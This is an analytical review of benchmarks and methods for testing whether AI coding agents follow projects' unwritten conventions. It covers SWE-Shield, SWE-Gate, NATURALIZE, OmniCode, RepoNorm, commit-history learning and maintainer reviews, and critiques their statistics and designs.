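In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SWE-Shield from issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with much larger code changes. Their requirements, which they call design constraints, each describe a design problem and one or more ways to handle it, with the conditions under which each option applies and code from the original pull request.

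A tool called DesignHunter extracts the constraints in two stages. In the first, a language model reads each review thread six comments at a time and lists the separate suggestions with their reasons, leaving out procedural ones. In the second, DesignHunter compares the first and last versions of the patch. A suggestion counts as adopted if the lines under discussion changed and a model judges that the old lines violated the suggestion and the new ones satisfy it.

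In the second stage, DesignHunter groups similar suggestions, and a model merges those that concern the same problem into one constraint. The grouping could show which requests several reviewers had made, but a suggestion that resembles no other still becomes its own constraint, so one-off remarks can survive. Requiring that the contributor adopted the suggestion does little to filter these out, because a contributor who wants a patch merged has good reason to go along with a reviewer's personal taste.

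The researchers matched each issue with constraints from the review of the pull request that fixed it, and with other constraints from the same repository that resembled the changes in the fix. Two annotators checked all 2,458 proposed matches, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 1,787 matches, which cover 495 issues in six projects, an average of about 3.6 constraints per issue.

Taking constraints from the review of the fix itself holds agents to an unusual standard. DesignHunter marks a suggestion as adopted only if it finds that the contributor's first version violated it. An agent gets no review, so it has to meet requirements that the contributor met only after a reviewer pointed them out. The published procedure also sets no cutoff date, so a constraint from another pull request may be newer than the issue. An agent may therefore violate a constraint because it failed to learn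 from the project's records, or because the records did not yet contain it.

Some violations of these constraints are also close to ordinary bugs. In one of the paper's examples, a Django feature produced duplicate results, and an early fix removed them with `distinct()`. Developers later reverted that fix because it did not handle duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL. Nearly ten years after the first fix, reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that uses `Exists()`. An agent running on Gemini 3 Pro used `distinct()` and passed all of SWE-bench's tests. Django's maintainers would probably reject its patch, but a functional test on PostgreSQL might also have caught the problem.

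A better example of a convention is that Django's file-locking code should catch only `BlockingIOError`, which signals that an operation would have to wait. Catching every operating-system error, as the agent's patch did, could change behaviour that existing programs rely on.

### How SWE-Shield's judge decides

Three language models judge each patch against each constraint. Each model first checks whether the constraint applies to what the patch does, then labels it neutral if it does not apply and satisfied or violated if it does. The final label is satisfied or violated only if at least two models agree on it, and neutral otherwise.

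At least two of the three models agreed in about 95 per cent of cases, but three judges picking among three labels at random would produce a majority in about 78 per cent. More usefully, two experts checked the judge's work on a sample of 318 patches, and the judge matched the human labels 80.8 per cent of the time.

Yu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 for this comparison. With three equally common labels, 80.8 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.71, so the higher figure may measure something else, such as agreement between the two experts. Either way, the judge disagrees with people often enough to affect the results, because one wrong label can change the outcome for a whole issue.

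### What SWE-Shield found

The table shows percentages of all issues. A patch meets its constraints only if at least one constraint applies and the patch satisfies all that apply.

| Agent and model | Source of issues | Passed the tests | Met its constraints | Violated at least one | None applied | Passed and met its constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pro | 13.4 | 41.5 | 39.9 | 18.6 | 4.7 |
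| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Pro | 18.2 | 40.7 | 43.1 | 16.2 | 7.5 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | Pro | 30.4 | 39.1 | 41.1 | 19.8 | 13.8 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.7 | 50.2 | 37.2 | 12.6 | 22.5 |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70.2 | 32.6 | 43.4 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.8 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 30.0 |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77.0 | 42.8 | 36.2 | 21.0 | 34.6 |

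Yu and colleagues conclude that fewer than half of the resolved issues fully satisfy their constraints, which is true for six of the seven agents. Among patches that passed the tests, the share that also met their constraints ranges from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent.

However, some of the remaining patches violated no constraint. The paper's column for patches that passed the tests but violated a constraint evidently includes neutral cases, because for Gemini 3 Pro it contains 42.4 per cent of all patches, although only 36.2 per cent violated any constraint.

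Whether a patch passed the tests had almost no association with whether it met its constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was at most 0.12 for any agent, and none of the associations was statistically significant. Errors by the judge would make a real association look weaker, but nothing in these results suggests that functional tests could replace checking the constraints.

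The violation rates are hard to interpret without a human baseline. Yu and colleagues noticed that some developer-approved patches did not fully follow the relevant constraints, but they do not give a rate. When maintainers accepted such a patch, the constraint may not have been binding in that case, or the maintainers may have overlooked the violation. Agent patches that violate constraints on 37 per cent of issues could be much worse than the accepted patches or not very different.

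In another experiment, the researchers gave four models the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their first patches. The share of issues with a violation fell from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9 to 35.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after the revision.

Most violations remained even when the agents could see the constraints, so not knowing them seems to explain only a small part of the failures. But the judge disagrees with people in about one case in five, so it would report many violations even if the agents had followed every constraint. Also, no group revised its patches without seeing the constraints, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

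### How SWE-Gate builds a task

SWE-Gate, by He and colleagues (not the team that studied the Jinja and Tiktoken patches), uses only requirements that a test can check, so it doesn't need an AI judge. The requirements come from merged pull requests in established Python projects. A language model splits the review comments into separate requests, taking only what a reviewer explicitly said. Fixed rules then remove requests about workflow, formatting, naming and typing errors, those that concern only documentation or tests, and those too vague to verify.

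Another model examines the remaining requests along with the issue, the review and the code. It keeps a request only if the request adds something to the issue and a plausible patch could fix the issue without satisfying it. In one example, a contributor to Pydantic, a library for checking data, wanted the library to omit certain extra fields when converting data for output. The first version worked, but a reviewer objected that it changed a public format that other programs relied on, and proposed an additional parameter instead. Separate tests can check that the fields are omitted and that the public format stays the same.

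Each surviving request becomes a "constraint seed", which records the reviewer's intention without the project's incidental details, along with the kind of bug and the situations in which it applies. An agent then looks for a suitable place in a different repository, usually one with related functions, and builds a new task there.

One such task concerns unsupported data types. It uses the code in pandas, a Python library for tables, that exports a table to a file for the statistics program Stata. The code chooses a format for each column according to its data type. The task is built in four steps:

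1. The building agent creates a bug by deleting the branch that handles unsupported types, so that the export silently accepts them.
2. It writes a functional test, which tries to export a column of an unsupported type and expects an error. The test passes on the original code and fails on the code with the bug.
3. It writes a constraint test, which tries to export a column of complex numbers and also requires the error message to contain "complex128", the name of the type.
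4. It writes two repairs. The non-compliant patch raises an error that does not name the type, while the gold patch raises one that does.

The issue description asks only for an explicit error, so both repairs do what it asks. The researchers run the tests on every version of the code and keep the task only if the results match this pattern:

| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
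|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes | Not required |
| With the bug | Fails | Not required |
| With the non-compliant patch | Passes | Fails |
| With the gold patch | Passes | Passes |

The non-compliant patch fixes the bug but fails the constraint test, which proves that the constraint requires more than fixing the bug. The gold patch proves that an agent can satisfy both requirements. SWE-Shield does not prove either point for its constraints.

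These checks cannot show that a task is realistic, so a language model screens the candidates for problems such as a test that enforces something the written constraint does not mention. People then inspect every remaining task. The final benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 repositories. About half involve the behaviour or content of errors, nearly half involve data formats, metadata or types, and some involve both.

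### Results with and without the constraint

Each model attempted every task twice with the same harness and hidden tests, once with only the issue description and once with the written constraint as well. The table gives compliance as a percentage of functional successes and the other two measures as percentages of all 303 tasks.

| Model | Functional success, without | With | Compliance, without | With | Joint success, without | With |
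|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 41.3 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 | 61.7 | 50.7 | 64.2 | 36.3 | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 46.4 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Knowing the constraint clearly helped GPT-5.5. Its joint successes rose from 125 to 160, while its functional successes barely changed (229 before, 227 after). The other models' gains were smaller and less certain. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples, the gain in joint success is about 2.9 standard errors for GPT-5.5, 1.2 for DeepSeek and 0.8 for GPT-5.4-mini. A case-by-case comparison could be more sensitive, but each model made only one attempt per task in each condition.

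The compliance columns exaggerate the benefit for the weaker models because the rates with and without the constraint are based on different sets of patches. Without the constraint, 48 of GPT-4o-mini's patches passed the functional tests, and 10 of those complied. With it, 28 passed, and 13 of those complied. The compliance rate rose from 21 to 46 per cent, although only three more patches both passed and complied. If that number had stayed at 10, the rate would still have risen to 36 per cent because fewer patches passed the functional tests.

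GPT-5.4-mini produced 40 fewer patches that worked but broke the constraint. In net terms, three quarters of that drop came from patches that no longer worked. As a possible explanation, He and colleagues suggest that an extra requirement makes the repair more complex and may draw an agent away from a simpler patch that would have worked.

The study's main finding is that 221 of 644 functionally successful patches, or 34 per cent, failed the constraint test. The agents were given the constraint for all of these patches, so the figure does not measure whether they can infer it. The condition that withholds the constraint measures inference only where the repository contains evidence of the requirement.

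### General care or local convention

SWE-Gate is a doubtful test of local convention because it leaves out many of the requests most specific to a project and moves the rest to other projects, whose maintainers may never have made such requests.

The filter would remove a request for the changelog entry that the Jinja agent forgot. Such requests are common. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) sorted about 19,000 review comments on agents' pull requests by theme, and found that 11.4 per cent concerned documentation, including changelogs, and 10.3 per cent concerned style. In SWE-CC, a local file of rules helped agents most with arbitrary rules, such as those on commit messages. SWE-Shield also leaves out procedural requests and simple style rules, so neither benchmark is likely to test whether an agent adds a changelog entry.

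He and colleagues filter these requests out because they want each verdict to come from running code, and they note that language models can be subjective and biased judges. The disagreements between SWE-Shield's judge and its human experts support this concern. But a program can check many formatting and naming rules, as the SWE-CC checkers do, so the need for an automatic verdict does not justify excluding all these requests. Requiring a separate behavioural test excludes more of them, because a badly named variable does not change what a program does.

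The paper gives several reasons for moving constraints to other repositories. A constraint applies to a particular kind of code and cannot be attached to an unrelated issue, so it needs a new bug built around it. If the original issue were reused, its published solution would match the task exactly, and a model might remember it. Moving a constraint also yields several tasks from one review comment. These are good reasons for a benchmark of careful repair, and protection against memorisation is valuable in any test.

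The test takes a requirement from a reviewer in one project and applies it to another project, whose maintainers may never have asked for it, so the reviewer's insider judgement does not carry over. The screening steps check that the constraint arises naturally in its new setting, but a requirement can be natural in a repository without being a convention there. The validation does not require the original code to pass the constraint test, so a task could enforce something that the project itself does not do.

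The unsupported-type task, for example, requires an error message that names the offending type. Such a message is helpful in almost any program, and an experienced programmer might write one without reading anything else in pandas. GPT-5.5 met this requirement in more than half of its functional successes without being shown it, which could reflect good habits, cues in the surrounding code, or both.

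The kinds of constraint that agents met least often also seem general, since programmers in most projects would expect a repair to meet them. Even when shown the constraint, the three stronger models complied in only 46 to 63 per cent of their functionally successful patches when a repair had to cover more than the reported case. When it had to release files or other resources properly, they complied in 54 to 63 per cent, although these rates imply only 13 to 16 patches per model. The models did better, at 74 to 82 per cent, when they had to preserve the distinction between a missing value and an empty one, which may depend more on how a particular program uses the two.

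Some transferred constraints may still match local conventions. A tester could identify them by running the constraint test on the original code and then looking for the same practice elsewhere in the repository. The tester could also show the non-compliant and gold patches to the project's maintainers, much as *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) submits agents' patches for maintainers to review. If the maintainers would accept both patches to the Stata export, the missing type name is a flaw in the error message but not a breach of a pandas convention.

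## Inferring conventions from existing code and commit history

Reviewers rarely mention conventions that contributors rarely break, so the evidence for these conventions is in the code and its commit history. The oldest tests of this kind are automatic style checks, which checked code for consistency long before agents wrote code.

### Fixed rules and learned style

A formatter, such as Black, rewrites code into a standard layout. A linter checks code without running it and reports anything that breaks its rules, such as an unused import. Both give the same result every time, which makes them convenient for scoring, but somebody has to choose the rules first. Passing is also weak evidence that an agent has learned a convention, because an agent that runs the project's formatter before committing will get the layout right without knowing the convention.

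Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, tried to learn coding conventions from existing code. In their example, a Microsoft developer submitted a class with parameters called `res` and `str`. The class worked, but a reviewer objected that the names did not convey enough, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. A general-purpose linter could flag `res` as short, but it could not propose the name this team would use.

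Their system, NATURALIZE, uses an n-gram model, which estimates how likely each name, keyword or symbol is from the few that come before it (four, in the evaluation). It trains on the project's own files. To judge a name, it collects other names that appear in similar surroundings and scores each version of the code:

s(y) = (1/N) log P(y),

where y is a piece of code with N names, keywords and symbols, and P(y) is its probability under the model. A higher score means that the code looks more like the rest of the project. NATURALIZE suggests a change only if the new version beats the original by a set margin. If some of the project's empty methods have a space between their braces and others do not, it suggests nothing.

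This method considers a name's context rather than simply favouring common names. The name `i` is common in most programs, but it rarely follows the type `QueryResults`, so it would score badly there. The model also treats all rare names as a single "unknown" symbol, which lets it learn that unusual names suit some contexts.

Allamanis and colleagues tested NATURALIZE on ten popular Java projects. They trained it on all but one of a project's files and checked whether it could recover the names in the remaining file. When it had to make suggestions for half of the names, its top suggestions included the original about 94 per cent of the time. For formatting, the figure was 98 per cent. The results show that a project's style can be predicted from its code, but not that its maintainers would object to a different name.

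Catching violations was harder. The researchers changed one name or one piece of spacing in some methods and left others unchanged. When allowed to wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of the unchanged methods, NATURALIZE caught 40 per cent of the changed ones.

They also sought insiders' judgment by submitting 18 patches with suggested renamings to five projects. Four projects merged at least some of them, although the paper gives the total accepted as 14 in one place and 12 in another. The developers of JUnit, a testing framework, rejected a change from `e` to `t`, saying "we should consistently use e." The researchers then showed them the places in JUnit's code that had prompted the suggestion, and the developers renamed those instead. NATURALIZE had correctly identified a pattern in the code, but the pattern violated the project's convention and nobody had noticed.

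### Fixing a linter's list of violations

*OmniCode* includes a more recent use of linters, with 415 tasks in which an agent has to fix style violations in existing Python, C++ and Java code. Each task gives the agent the linter's report on one file, with about nine violations on average. If the repository's tests still pass afterwards, the score is

max((violations fixed − new violations) / original violations, 0).

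If any test fails, the score is zero. The best average scores, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, were 61 per cent for Python, 36 per cent for C++ and 27 per cent for Java.

The agents' scores are much lower than the share of violations they fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 96 per cent of the Python violations but scored 57 per cent, partly because it introduced about one new violation for every three original ones. In Java, the reported figures imply about five new violations for each original one. These figures are nearly the same for all five models, even though one produced a patch in fewer than half of its tasks. Such different models are unlikely to introduce violations at the same rate, so part of the count may come from how the linter was run.

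The agent receives a list of violations, so this is a rule-supplied test. The rules come from the general catalogues of three linters rather than from the projects themselves, and the researchers removed trivial ones such as extra spaces. One Java rule requires a single return statement in each method, and another requires at least one constructor in each class. The violations were already in the projects' code, so maintainers had presumably accepted many of them, and an agent that fixed them all could make a file less like the files around it. The benchmark measures whether an agent can fix listed violations without breaking the code. Its designers point out that a tester could substitute an organisation's own rules. The test would then cover local conventions, but the agent would still not have to infer them.

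### What style checks miss

A linter usually applies a rule based on a file's location or the form of the code. It could not easily distinguish Jinja's `max` from `sum`, which are in the same file but handle empty lists differently because they have different purposes.

Exemptions from a rule cause similar trouble. One of the Python rules in *OmniCode* warns against catching every kind of error at once. That is usually good advice, but a program that runs plug-ins written by strangers may have to catch every error to avoid crashing. Its maintainers can switch off the warning at that point in the code. A contributor who wants to catch every error somewhere else has to understand why the maintainers did so to know whether the exemption applies there too.

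Other duties lie outside the code, like the changelog entry that the Jinja agent forgot. The SWE-CC checkers can grade commit messages and release notes, but the researchers based the checkers on documentation, so they do not cover unwritten conventions. Even when an instruction is written down, the finished work may not show whether the agent followed it, so *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines which instructions in files such as AGENTS.md a tester can verify from an agent's commits.

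Style checks are also bad at detecting missing code. Nothing in the Tiktoken patch looked out of place, but it lacked a repair step that the existing code had. A tool that scores each line for familiarity would miss this because it scores only the lines that are present.

### Copying the nearest example

An agent can read existing code and work out which pattern to follow. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Precedent or Intent?* with a small web service they built for managing tasks and projects. It had six endpoints (addresses that other programs call to read or change data), three for creating, updating and listing tasks and three for doing the same with projects. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task. For each choice of style, such as whether to give the task's identifier as a number or as text, hidden tests accepted both options. The study covered six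 such choices and four agents, with 15 runs for each combination.

When the researchers removed all six endpoints, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all six endpoints were present and used the opposite style, the agents followed that style in 359 of 360 runs. The researchers told the agents to follow the existing code's conventions, so the agents did not have to think of looking for them, but did not tell them what the conventions were. The runs without endpoints provide a control that most of the studies so far lack, and they rule out habit as an explanation.

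The researchers then gave the agents conflicting examples. The table shows how often agents chose a style used in only some of the task files or only some of the project files, while all the other files used the alternative.

| Files using the style | In task files | In project files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 21% (74 of 359) | 0% (0 of 360) |
| 2 of 3 | 49% (175 of 360) | 0% (0 of 359) |
| 3 of 3 | 96% (347 of 360) | 4% (13 of 360) |

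The agents mostly copied code that dealt with the same kind of data and gave the rest of the repository little weight, even when it was in their context. In 45 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an identifier format when the project files differed from the task files. The project files appeared in its context in all 45, and 22 of the transcripts discuss the conflict.

Even among the task files, some examples influenced the agent much more than others. In one test of how to capitalise field names, Sonnet adopted the style in 11 of 15 runs when a single example appeared in the file that lists tasks, but in none when two examples appeared in the other task files. The study does not explain why. The agent may be copying the code that lists tasks because it most resembles code that returns a single task, rather than estimating what most of the project does.

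Following the nearest code is sensible, and a careful newcomer would often do the same, but it reveals only the conventions used there. If a project has adopted a new style everywhere except in one old part of the codebase, an agent working there will probably continue the old style.

These tests also involve choices that the agent cannot avoid, since an identifier has to be either a number or text. The Tiktoken agent's new encoding mode could handle ordinary text without the repair step, so nothing forced the agent to consider whether the step was needed. Near-perfect imitation when a choice is unavoidable is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will handle a choice it can overlook.

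Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in four open-source projects, after rewriting the existing code to create the patterns they needed. This time, they gave the agents no instruction on which style to choose. The agents followed the local way of handling errors in all 945 working patches that the researchers could classify. They matched the local response format less consistently. When the local code placed responses inside an outer field called `data`, the agents did the same in 148 of 210 runs. Sonnet never did so in 30 runs on one project. Because the researchers planted the patterns, they knew which answer matched, but no maintainer had chosen these patterns as conventions.

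In the same study, agents followed a written rule more reliably than an example. All six endpoints of the small service used the opposite of the requested style. When a sentence stated the new style and its priority over existing code, agents produced a working patch in that style in 59 of 60 runs. When they were given a snippet of code in the new style, with no statement of priority, they did so in 38. Sonnet ignored the snippet in all 15 runs on identifiers, presumably because the snippet was one example against the six existing endpoints.

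### From a pattern to a rule with limits

To extend a pattern beyond the nearest file, an agent needs to know where it stops. He and colleagues, who studied the Jinja and Tiktoken patches, built a system called RepoNorm to work this out before any task begins. It searches a repository for conventions, which the study calls norms, checks them and writes them up for coding agents to read. It represents each norm as

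n = (r, s, c, e),

where r is the rule, s is its scope (the files or other artifacts it governs), c is the condition that triggers it and e is any exception.

RepoNorm has two ways of finding candidate conventions. The explicit method reads documentation, configuration files and automated workflows. From the sentence "For new tests, use pytest," a language model would extract the rule "use pytest", the scope `tests/` and the condition "when adding new tests", with no exception. The system confirms that the quotation is real, and another model call checks that the candidate is no broader than the sentence. This check should catch a version that requires pytest for all existing tests, even if the quotation is accurate.

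The implicit way starts from code. For Jinja's filters, it works as follows:

1. A language model describes what individual functions do. It notices that `first` and `random` both return an undefined value for an empty list, although they detect the empty list differently.
2. From these observations, a model proposes that every filter that reduces a sequence to a single value returns an undefined value when the sequence is empty.
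3. RepoNorm lists all the functions in the file that contains the filters. This is the population against which it will check the proposal.
4. It inspects the functions and labels each one as support, a counterexample, ineligible or unknown. `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support the proposal, while `sum` and `join` are counterexamples.
5. A model uses the counterexamples to narrow the proposal to filters that select an element from their input. RepoNorm checks the new version, and `sum` and `join` are now ineligible.

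Searching for counterexamples is the main improvement over copying a nearby function. It could keep an agent from applying the pattern used in `first` and `random` to a new filter that adds up prices.

Narrowing a rule is also risky, because almost any pattern looks consistent once its exceptions are excluded. The Jinja rule is convincing because a filter that selects an element has nothing to select from an empty list, while zero is a natural total for no numbers. But the recheck uses the same functions that shaped the narrower rule, so a better test would be whether filters added to Jinja later also follow the rule. RepoNorm allows only one round of narrowing at this stage and one more during final verification, which limits how far it can tailor a rule to the evidence.

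For large populations of functions, RepoNorm may inspect only a sample, and it records how many functions it left out. Even if 20 randomly chosen functions all follow a rule, as many as 14 per cent of a large population could break it, at 95 per cent confidence.

Candidates from both sources then go through a final check, in which RepoNorm can search the Git history. Each search addresses a specific question about a candidate, such as whether the behaviour for empty lists survived when Jinja's developers moved the asynchronous filters. RepoNorm looks for changes to the relevant code within a fixed budget, rather than reading the whole history for habits. It counts moved code as a copy, not as independent support, and distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that could not be completed because the history was missing or cut short.

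A model then judges the evidence without seeing the earlier stage's overall conclusion, which it might otherwise repeat. RepoNorm accepts the candidate rule, rejects it or holds it for review. Rejection requires evidence in the current code. For example, RepoNorm would reject a rule that `sum` must return an undefined value, because `sum` returns zero. A sound rule with a doubtful scope goes to review.

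### Whether the extracted rules help agents

He et al. tested RepoNorm on RepoNormBench, which has 121 programming tasks from six Python projects and 160 reference norms. They ran the agent with no extra guidance, with documentation generated by CodeWiki, a system that explains how a repository works, and with RepoNorm's package. The CodeWiki condition helps separate the effect of the norms from the effect of reading more about the project.

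RepoNorm had already inferred the norms, so the agents only had to find the relevant ones in the package and follow them. The compliance rates in the table therefore measure how useful the package was, not whether the coding agents could infer conventions. Contribution norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs, version notes in the code, style and type annotations. Behavioural norms cover how the program runs, its public interfaces, compatibility and dependencies. Unstated norms are those the task description does not mention. Each rate is an average over tasks and excludes norms that the checks could not decide. Both gains compare RepoNorm with no guidance.

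| Model | Norms | No guidance (%) | CodeWiki (%) | RepoNorm (%) | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | All | 65.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Contribution | 33.8 | 34.8 | 49.2 | 15.4 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Behavioural | 96.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Unstated | 52.1 | 52.4 | 61.3 | 9.2 | 17.7 |
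| Qwen 3.5 Flash | All | 63.9 | 62.2 | 68.7 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contribution | 32.2 | 29.3 | 43.4 | 11.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Behavioural | 94.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Unstated | 50.1 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | All | 57.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Contribution | 25.3 | 25.6 | 33.3 | 8.0 | 31.6 |
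| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Behavioural | 87.6 | 87.8 | 90.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Unstated | 43.4 | 42.8 | 49.7 | 6.3 | 14.6 |

The paper's headline figures for compliance are relative gains. DeepSeek's 45 per cent improvement on contribution norms is a rise in compliance from about 34 to 49 per cent, so it still broke about half of them. The gains in functional success are in percentage points, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

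RepoNorm improved every model's compliance with norms overall, and with contribution norms and unstated norms in particular. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these gains exclude zero. CodeWiki's documentation had little effect, so extra information about the project does not explain the improvement. The changes in compliance with behavioural norms could all be due to chance. DeepSeek and Qwen already followed about 95 per cent of behavioural norms, which left little room for improvement.

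Functional success was also higher with RepoNorm, by 9.1 percentage points for DeepSeek, 7.4 for Qwen and 5.8 for Gemini, but none of these gains was statistically significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons. CodeWiki raised functional success by about as much for DeepSeek and Gemini, so any real gain for those models may come from general information about the code. Out of 121 tasks, joint success rose from 4 to 10 for DeepSeek, from 3 to 6 for Qwen and from 1 to 2 for Gemini, but these differences were not significant after correction.

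It is unclear how much of the improvement came from conventions that RepoNorm inferred, because the study did not test the explicit and implicit parts separately. The largest gains were in contribution norms, which projects often write down, as Jinja does. Behavioural norms, which include unwritten practices such as Tiktoken's repair step, barely changed. These results are consistent with RepoNorm helping agents mostly by finding written rules for them, although unstated conventions of style or documentation could also have contributed.

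RepoNorm's own performance is better evidence about inference, but it is mixed too. In a sample of 300 entries from its packages, 86 per cent were correct in every detail. The packages fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms and partly covered another 28. When an automated reviewer accepted more of the doubtful candidates, full coverage rose to 84 norms and the share of correct entries fell to 75 per cent. The researchers did not give this larger package to the coding agents, so the study cannot show whether the extra norms would have been worth the extra mistakes.

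The paper reports no check of RepoNorm's reference norms by the projects' maintainers. With help from two OpenAI models, He and colleagues compiled the norms from each project's documentation, configuration, code and tests. They then reviewed a sample of 42 norms and found all of them valid. Two human reviewers also rechecked 140 of RepoNorm's entries, but the paper does not describe them as maintainers. The lack of a maintainer check matters least for a norm like Jinja's changelog requirement, which the guide states outright. For a norm based on a pattern in the code, the researchers could have made the same mistake as NATURALIZE did with JUnit.

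The automated checks are reliable on most points but lenient about documentation. The researchers tested them on patches that deliberately broke particular norms, and the checks caught 302 of 341 violations. All 39 misses involved misleading documentation, because the documentation checks test only whether a relevant change was made, not whether the new text is true. RepoNorm's advantage remained when the researchers left those checks out.

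### Learning from past commits

RepoNorm uses commit history only to settle questions about rules it has already proposed. Li and colleagues make history the main source in a method they call Online Repository Memory. Their agent attempts a past change before seeing the experts' version, then compares its attempt with the real diff (the exact lines the experts added and removed). After each comparison, it updates a document of reusable advice, which the study calls skills, by adding entries, correcting them or withdrawing those that the diff contradicts.

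A diff on its own shows one acceptable answer among many. If an agent attempts the same change first, it can compare its attempt with the diff and see which of its habits the experts did not share, such as writing a new helper function when the repository already had one. This is similar to learning from a reviewer's objection, except that the agent has to guess which differences mattered, since an expert may have arranged the code differently for no particular reason.

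The study covers a single internal repository, used for training AI systems. From 2,738 commits, the researchers selected 386 that seemed to contain something worth learning. They sampled the 24 practice changes and the 7 later test changes from those 386. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, either revised one set of notes after each practice change or made separate notes and merged them afterwards. It learned either from all the practice changes or only from those in the same category as the test task, such as concurrency or testing.

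Two of the measures compare the agent's patch with the experts' patch. File overlap is the number of files that both changed, divided by the number that either changed. Excess length is how much longer the agent's patch is than the experts'.

| Notes | File overlap with notes (%) | File overlap without (%) | Excess length with notes (%) | Excess length without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised in turn, all changes | 80 | 61 | 69 | 159 |
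| Merged, same category | 80 | 68 | 62 | 88 |
| Merged, all changes | 81 | 72 | 80 | 106 |
| Revised in turn, same category | 71 | 71 | 122 | 113 |

The agent with notes did better in three of the four settings, and its file overlap averaged 78 per cent across all four, compared with 68 per cent for the agent without notes. But the results are noisy. The agent without notes should perform about the same in every setting, since it had no notes to vary, yet its file overlap ranges from 61 to 72 per cent. The largest gain, 19 points, is partly due to an unusually low comparison score.

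The average also covers only seven tasks, so going from no overlap to complete overlap on a single task raises it by 14 points. In the study's best example, the agent with notes edited exactly the right file to fix a concurrency bug, while the other agent edited an unrelated file.

Two language models also compared the patches in pairs, with the experts' patch as a reference. In the setting with merged notes from the same category, the agent with notes won more often on matching the experts' logic (50 per cent of comparisons, against 25 for the agent without notes) and on avoiding redundant code (54 against 41). It won less often on changing the right places (25 against 41) and on following the repository's code style (27 against 38). The remaining comparisons were ties. The notes may have taught the agent which existing functions to reuse, which is a kind of convention, but they did not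 make its code look more like the repository's.

None of these measures shows whether a maintainer would accept the patch. An agent could solve the problem well in a different file, or imitate the experts' patch closely but introduce a bug. The researchers say they evaluate functional correctness, but the paper reports no test results.

The study also does not show whether the blind attempts are necessary, because Li and colleagues compared their agent only with one that had no notes. Isolating the value of the attempts would also require an agent that read the same 24 diffs and wrote notes without attempting the changes first. Other systems learn from commit history without blind attempts. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) uses a language model to turn past commits into structured examples that an agent can retrieve, and *CommitDistill* (2026) extracts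 facts, skills and patterns from commits with fixed text-matching rules, processing 10,000 commits in under four seconds.

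## Insider judgement as the yardstick

Maintainers may reject a patch that closely resembles an expert's, or accept one that solves the problem in a different file. A test of conventions therefore needs a score that agrees with their verdicts. A tester can approximate those verdicts with programs that check the work, language models that judge it, records of what happened to real contributions, or recruited maintainers. Even recruited maintainers are a substitute, because they won't have to maintain the code they accept.

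### What a match would mean

Suppose an agent submits the Jinja patch without its changelog entry. One maintainer might request the entry, another might add it herself and merge the patch, and a third might not notice. A sensible target is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen insider, reviewing as she normally would, objects that the patch breaks a convention. An agent matches insider judgement if its patches are no more likely to draw such objections than those of the project's regular contributors.

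This definition requires a reason as well as a verdict, because maintainers can reject a patch that follows every convention if it doesn't work or they don't want the feature. They can also overlook a breach when a fix is urgent.

A program or model that judges patches needs a different standard from one that writes them, because it has to predict maintainers' verdicts. It could reasonably replace a maintainer if it agreed with her colleagues about as often as she does.

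### Asking maintainers directly

For a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers to review agents' patches. They came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis covers 95 issues and the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to come from a side check on patches that had failed. In the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every failed patch.

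METR put each patch in a private copy of the repository in its historical state. The maintainers, who did not know whether a person or a model had written the patch, either accepted it or requested changes. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

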